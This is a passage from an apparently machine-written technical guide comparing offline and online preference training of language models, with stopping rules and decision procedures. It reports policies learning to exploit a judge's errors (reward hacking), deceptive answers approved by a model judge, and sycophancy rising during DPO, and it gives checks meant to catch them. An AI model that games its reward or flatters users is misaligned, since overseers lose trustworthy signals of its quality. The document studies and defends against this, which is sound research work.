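A warning sign should prompt a fresh check of the answers, and the decision to stop training should depend on the result. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge was accepting many more wrong answers before the accuracy of the policy's sampled answers peaked. The start of exploitation and the best stopping point can therefore differ, but much of the later gain in accuracy came from more consistent sampling, so it is only a modest reason to continue.

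### A stopping rule

The decision to stop training must be based on a check by people or by a program that can verify answers, because another language model would have approved the deceptive policies in the Meta and Yale study. The rule below is one workable way to make that decision, and its numbers should change with the task and budget.

1. Before training, set aside prompts that neither the policy nor the judge will train on. Include some problems with checkable answers even if the run is about open-ended requests. People miss things too: one wrong answer that fooled Wang's strongest judge was sound until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

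2. Choose an interval shorter than the time exploitation took in the pilots. In Wang's experiments, judges came to accept 30 per cent of the kinds of wrong answers they had once rejected after about 13 to 49 steps, depending on the judge and policy. A check every 100 steps would have come too late.

3. At each check, have people compare 200 answers from the current policy with answers from the best checkpoint so far, without telling them which is which. If the two are equally good, the current policy's win rate will fall below 43 per cent only about once in 40 checks. If its true win rate has dropped to 40 per cent, the check will catch it about four times in five.

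4. If the win rate falls below 43 per cent, pause and repeat the check on new prompts. Over 20 checks, a single threshold would stop a healthy run 37 per cent of the time, and requiring confirmation reduces that to about 1 per cent. Twenty checks need 4,000 comparisons, or about $4,000 at a dollar each.

5. Pause as well if the judge's score has risen over two successive intervals without any gain in the human comparisons or the checkable problems. A policy can stay near a 50 per cent win rate while it learns nothing except how to please the judge.

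6. Read 100 of the answers that the judge scored highest, whatever the numbers say. A trick that appears in 3 per cent of them will show up at least once 95 per cent of the time.

7. After a confirmed failure, return to the last checkpoint that passed, repair the judge, and measure its exposure again before resuming. Continuing from the exploited policy is risky, as Wolf and colleagues found.

Human labels used to repair a judge can't also be used to test whether the repair worked. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on a small subset of software projects until it matched human labels 80 per cent of the time, but on the full set the same prompt matched them only 51.9 per cent of the time. Each repair therefore needs a new batch of human labels, and a developer should budget for these from the start of an online run.

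## Choosing between offline and online training

Offline training avoids most of the monitoring and repair that an online run needs, but the best policy it can reach with a given judge is usually worse. Offline training makes sense when the harm from the judge's errors in an online run would outweigh the benefit of a potentially better policy.

### A controlled comparison from 2024

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, asked why online training tends to produce better policies than offline training even when both use the same verdicts. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge to relabel four existing datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open chat. The offline policies trained directly on these labels. For the online policies, the researchers first trained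 a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge new answers. The online policies therefore learned from a judge that could be wrong, without access to the gold judge.

All the policies in the main comparison minimized the same loss,

$$\Big(\log g_\theta(y_w) - \log g_\theta(y_l) - m\Big)^2$$

where $g_\theta$ is again the factor by which the policy has changed an answer's probability and $m$ is a fixed target. Unlike the DPO loss, this one is lowest at a finite gap between winner and loser, so endless widening of that gap can't explain the results.

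Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, using the gold judge to compute win rates against a fixed opponent. Both offline and online training over-optimized, improving the policy at first and then making it worse. At the same divergence, online training generally did better, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarization and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the difference, because they covered a range of settings while the online runs used only one.

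They then tested five other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Save all pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on open chat |
| The recorded answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| The online judge ranks answers more accurately than an offline policy does | Compare policies' ranking accuracy with their win rates | The judge was more accurate, but accuracy didn't predict win rates |
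| Losses that contrast two answers work badly offline | Train only on the winner of each pair | The gap mostly remained, except on open chat |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from hardware rounding differences. Shuffling the pairs removed most of online training's advantage, even though the answers and labels stayed the same. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the policy learning from answers it would write at that moment. A little shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that semi-online training on mathematics matched fully online training. With the winner-only loss, though, the shuffled data did about as well as online training, so the importance of order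 depends on the loss.

In the ranking test, offline policies ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the recorded pairs correctly and online policies ranked fewer than half, but the online policies wrote better answers. Offline training had lowered the probability of both answers in a recorded pair, with a larger drop for the losing answer. The policy could therefore rank the pair correctly without being any more likely to write the winning answer.

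Offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy or something close to it. A large difference between the two answers did not help if both came from much later policies. The experiments used small T5 models, an older design, and the size of the gap between offline and online training may well differ for current models.

### The NVIDIA experiment of 2025

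Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA repeated the comparison with larger models and varied the online judge. They began with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 example answers. Their "true" judge was Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a 340-billion-parameter reward model. For each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot users, the starting policy wrote several answers and the true judge scored them. The team then paired the highest-scoring answer, as the winner, with a random one as the loser.

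The main loss uses the judge's scores for four answers at once. It converts the judge's scores $r_i$ into shares $q_i$ and the policy's implied scores into shares $p_i$, then penalizes the difference:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta r_j}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{g_\theta(y_i)^{\beta}}{\sum_j g_\theta(y_j)^{\beta}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale of the judge's scores. For the four Moon answers with scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 and $\eta = 1$, the judge's shares are 0.78, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.01. The policy's shares all start at 0.25. Training pushes each answer's probability in proportion to $q_i - p_i$, which is +0.53 for the best answer and −0.24 for the worst. The push fades as the policy's implied scores approach the judge's.

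The same loss works on recorded answers and on new ones. In a third arm, the team trained a reward model for one pass over the preference data and used it as the online judge in place of the true one. The table gives win rates over the starting model on prompts like those in training, according to the true judge.

| Training | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline, four-answer loss | 70.2% | 77.1% |
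| Online, true judge, four-answer loss | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online, true judge, RLOO | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online, learned judge, four-answer loss | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Online, learned judge, RLOO | 57.3% | 52.6% |

With the true judge, online training beat offline training by more than 8 points when both used the same loss. With the learned judge, online training did much worse than offline training and barely improved on the starting 70B model. Results on the AlpacaEval prompts, which differ from the training prompts, show the same reversal. The algorithm also mattered, since offline DPO on the 70B model beat online RLOO with the true judge by 3 points. The 8B figures are averages of three runs, while each 70B figure comes from one run.

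The order reverses because offline training used the true judge's verdicts directly, while online training relied on a learned judge that had to generalize from those verdicts to new answers. Online training moved the policy towards answers the learned judge overrated. During the online runs, the learned judge's scores kept rising while the true judge's fell.

The true judge also chose which checkpoint to report, so the 57.3 and 52.9 per cent results depend on stopping at a good point in training. A developer without such a judge could easily have stopped later and done worse. No offline run used the learned judge's labels, so the results don't separate the loss caused by a poor judge from the loss caused by letting the policy search for that judge's errors.

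### What repeated rounds changed

The team also repeated the training three times. In each offline round, the latest policy generated new answers, the true judge scored them, and that policy became the new reference.

| Round | 8B, offline DPO | 70B, offline | 70B, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 75.9% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 76.1% | 85.2% | 88.3% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 90.3% | 90.1% |

The offline 70B model started almost 10 points behind and caught up by the third round, although online training kept a small lead on AlpacaEval prompts (93.8 against 92.2 per cent). Three offline rounds on the 8B model also beat its single online run. Much of the online advantage therefore seems to come from fresh answers, as Tang and colleagues' results suggest. But changing the reference model also let the policies move further from the original model, so fresh answers may not explain the whole gain.

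These rounds needed about 320,000 pairs. If people had supplied one verdict for each at a dollar apiece, the labels would have cost $320,000.

Sun and colleagues expect repeated offline rounds to be much less likely to cause reward hacking than online training, because there are usually fewer than ten rounds. Their experiment can't confirm this because the true judge was a reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, and a policy that learned to exploit its flaws would have recorded a higher win rate. This setup is acceptable for comparing algorithms, but the 85.7 per cent win rate shows how well training can optimise for a known judge, and people might rate the same policy lower. With an imperfect judge, the effects of selection compound from round to round, as the format-bias experiment showed.

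### Weighing the ceiling against the exploitation surface

The NVIDIA figures allow a rough calculation. Let $G$ be what a team gains by going online if its judge turns out to be as good as the true judge, and $L$ what it loses if its judge is as bad as the learned one. If the team thinks the judge is good with probability $p$, online training has the better expected result when

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

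For the 8B model with the four-answer loss, $G$ is 8.4 points and $L$ is 12.9, so the team should be at least 61 per cent confident. For the 70B model, where DPO was the best offline method, $G$ is 4.0 and $L$ is 28.8, which raises the threshold to 88 per cent. These thresholds are only illustrative, because most real judges fall between these two. Still, a small difference in the ceiling can justify going online only if a bad outcome is unlikely.

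The number of answers a judge scores is a poor measure of how open it is to exploitation. In this experiment, the 70B online runs lasted at most 250 steps, with 64 prompts per step and four answers per prompt, or at most 64,000 answers in all. The offline pairs contained 240,000. The online runs still did more damage with the learned judge, because each update shifted the next answers in the direction of the judge's errors.

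Other learned judges have done better. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both DPO and PPO on five preference datasets of at most 60,908 pairs. PPO with a reward model learned from the same pairs beat DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points over 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a clearer advantage for PPO with a strong reward model. PPO scored 58.6 on Arena-Hard and regular DPO scored 52.8, and no variant of DPO beat either of the online methods it tested on any of the three measures of quality. But in the RewardBench 2 experiments, whether PPO matched DPO depended on the judge's lineage and prompts.

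A judge trained on a team's own preference pairs may help an online run slightly, help it a lot, or ruin it. The team can train both offline and online and let people choose between the results. If the online run fails, it wastes only computing time and some human comparisons, provided the people notice the failure.

### Reasons to accept a lower ceiling

An offline dataset is finished before training starts, so developers can audit it, correct it or discard it. But correct labels can still teach a model unwanted behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in Olmo-3-7B, an open model, more than doubled during its offline DPO stage. The rate rose more when the training pairs simply matched a large model's answers with a small model's than when a GPT model had judged the pairs. Someone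 checking neutral pairs for wrong labels would have had no obvious reason to reject them.

A related risk with pairs from one strong and one weak model is that the policy can learn to recognize the stronger model's habits instead of the quality of its answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested such pairs and found average benchmark changes ranging from −3.0 to +1.6 per cent. The paper addresses the risk by using several models on each side, which makes any one model's habits a less reliable sign of the better answer.

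Offline training doesn't reward a flaw that appears in none of the sampled answers. But this protection is only partial, because DPO can still drift towards answers outside its data. The coverage theorems show that only a very broad dataset rules out this drift.

Drift can also make good answers worse. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a family of losses that includes DPO. Suppose the starting policy already matches people's preferences on some prompts but not on others. Under mild assumptions, if training brings the policy closer to those preferences on the second group, it must move the policy away from them on the first. At the starting policy, the implied score gap is zero for every pair, and for almost any set of verdicts the loss falls when that gap moves away from zero. The theorem doesn't quantify the damage. Online training with a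 KL penalty can have the same problem because it shares its ideal solution with DPO, but an online judge would at least score the changed answers.

**Developers can reproduce failures.** They can rerun an offline stage on the same file, remove a suspect group of pairs and see whether the fault disappears. The sycophancy study separated the effects of two groups of Olmo's pairs this way. With a complete log in the original order, developers can also replay an online run, as Tang and colleagues did. But a replay can't show what would have happened with a better judge, because the policy would then have written different answers.

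**Offline training takes less computing.** *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes DPO as having a clear advantage because only the policy's parameters have to stay in memory. In the study from Meta and Yale, judging took half of the GPU-hours of online training. When people supply the labels, the saving is a smaller share of the total budget, because 60,000 verdicts cost about $60,000 with either method. Ivison and colleagues say that PPO takes significantly more computing than DPO, but they did not measure the difference.

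Hu and colleagues also defend offline methods for prototypes and for teams with few resources, because they are simpler. They add that most comparisons favouring online training used DPO or similar losses, so a better offline loss might narrow the gap. In their test with an 8-billion-parameter model, a new loss scored 20.3 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, compared with 16.7 for DPO. They did not include an online method in that test, so it doesn't show whether the new loss narrows the gap.

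### What open-model developers chose, and why

Recent technical reports give several reasons for offline training but seldom include fear of reward hacking. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents offline DPO as a way to improve a model's abilities once further imitation has stopped helping. Its preference data pairs answers from a fairly strong model with much worse ones, following the delta-learning idea of Geng and colleagues. The model then goes through online training with rewards that a program can verify.

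The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes offline DPO on a preference dataset from the Olmo project and gives the same reason. The team's first attempt left the model less accurate than before preference training. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few parts of the network. The usual mechanism for spreading tokens evenly across those parts was set for much higher learning rates. After the team switched it off, DPO improved the answers while preserving the model's reasoning.

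*Command A* (2025), from Cohere, describes a pipeline that alternates between offline and online preference learning, partly to limit hacking of the reward model. The team used offline training to teach the model to follow instructions and use tools. For tool use, at least three annotators voted on each preference. The team trained the reward model for online training on about 4 million lower-quality examples and then on about 350,000 better ones. It made only one pass over each set because it found that a second pass made reward models collapse.

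A team worried about exploitation can still train online. The developers of InternLM2 encountered reward hacking during PPO and repaired the judge. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), 20 to 100 preference pairs aimed at one form of hacking were enough to prevent most of it. Their three rounds of repairs also included a slower, more thorough revision that took a lot of human annotation.

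The order of the stages also varies. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a Swiss project's report on its open models, describes running online training with verifiable rewards before DPO, the reverse of Olmo's order. The DPO stage uses what the team calls online pairs for the 8B model and a mixture of online and offline pairs for the 70B model. Readers can therefore learn little from a label such as "trained with DPO" about how fresh the answers were or how robust the judge had to be.

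### When a cautious offline stage precedes online training

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a cautious offline stage in a mixed pipeline made the later online stage less safe, contrary to what one might expect. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value should keep the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each policy online on school mathematics problems, using three small reward models jointly as the judge and a check of the final answer as the gold standard.

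To measure reward hacking, they divided the judge's score and the true accuracy each by its starting value, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the score ratio. They summed this gap over the periods of the run when it was positive.

| $\beta$ in the DPO stage | Accumulated positive gap |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

The totals rise with $\beta$, but three totals in random order would do so one time in six. The value of $\beta$ also set the strength of the penalty in the online stage, so the runs differed in more than their offline training. The gap was negative most of the time, falling as low as −3 million in the run with the lowest $\beta$, and the measure excludes those negative values. A ratio that large may simply mean that a starting score was close to zero.

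There are also problems with the suggested explanation that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's answers less varied, leaving it fewer ways to improve honestly. The measured variety was almost identical in all three policies, and the study's own proof implies that variety should increase with $\beta$. The study is a good reason to test the online stage separately after cautious offline training, but it doesn't justify lowering $\beta$.

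The sycophancy results are better evidence that one stage can leave a problem for the next. Sycophancy increased during Olmo's DPO stage, and the increase persisted through the online stage. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems could probably do little to correct it.

### A decision procedure

1. Sort the training prompts by the judge available for them. If a program can check the answers and rarely accepts wrong ones, train online on those prompts.

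2. For the other prompts, audit the recorded labels and train an offline baseline. Keep the checkpoint from before this stage, in case the labels teach something unwanted.

3. If there is money for more labels, spend it first on answers from the new policy, and then train another offline round.

4. Test the best available judge on the policy's own answers. Go on to a short online pilot only if the judge's errors have low exposure.

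5. Have people compare 400 answers from the online policy with 400 from the offline one, without knowing which is which. Adopt the online policy if it wins at least 55 per cent. An equally good policy would pass about once in 40 tries, and one with a true win rate of 60 per cent would pass about 98 per cent of the time. At a dollar per comparison, this costs $400.

6. Repeat the same checks for honesty, safety and sycophancy after every stage, whichever kind of training it used.

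Suppose a team has 60,000 human-labelled pairs of counselling answers and doesn't trust any available model to grade them. It should hold back about 2,000 pairs for testing and begin with offline DPO on the rest. If other models wrote the answers, it may help to fine-tune the policy on the better ones before DPO, so that the recorded answers resemble what the policy would write.

The closest evidence suggests that starting with online training would gain little. On 60,908 human-labelled pairs from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, offline training with DPO raised the average score of Ivison and colleagues' model from 56.8 to 57.8, and online training with PPO raised it to 57.9. More labels of the same kind would not have helped much either, since DPO on all 158,530 pairs scored 58.1. Which answers the labellers prefer matters more. DPO on 34,269 human judgments from the public website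 Chatbot Arena lowered the average to 51.5 and the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

New labels on the policy's own answers are therefore the better investment. Such labels helped a great deal in the NVIDIA rounds, but each later round used 100,000 pairs and a perfectly consistent judge. It is uncertain how much 5,000 or 10,000 human labels would add, so the team should buy one batch and measure the result before ordering another. The team can also train a reward model on its pairs and try a short online pilot. Because the NVIDIA team's learned judge did so badly, the offline policy should remain the default until the pilot's policy wins the human comparison.

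Online training is worth pursuing for a team with a reliable answer checker, such as dependable tests for mathematics or programming problems, because it can achieve better results than offline training. The team should first run the checker on 1,000 wrong answers from its own policy. If the checker accepts none, its false-positive rate on such answers is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Empty answers and lucky guesses need separate tests. Wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly slows training, but a checker that always rejects one correct format will teach the policy to avoid that format.

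Training doesn't have to be fully online. Refreshing the answers every 100 updates was enough in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs. Since running the checker takes almost no compute, there is little reason to keep using a single fixed dataset.

The checker can't test whether an explanation is clear or the tone suitable. For these qualities, the team can use recorded preferences, as Cohere did when it combined unit tests for code with preference pairs for style and documentation. It isn't settled whether this offline stage should come before or after the online one, so the team should try both orders on a small model. If it decides to train online for style as well, it should still include checkable problems, because Lanchantin and colleagues' policy lost 12 points of mathematical accuracy when trained only on ordinary requests.
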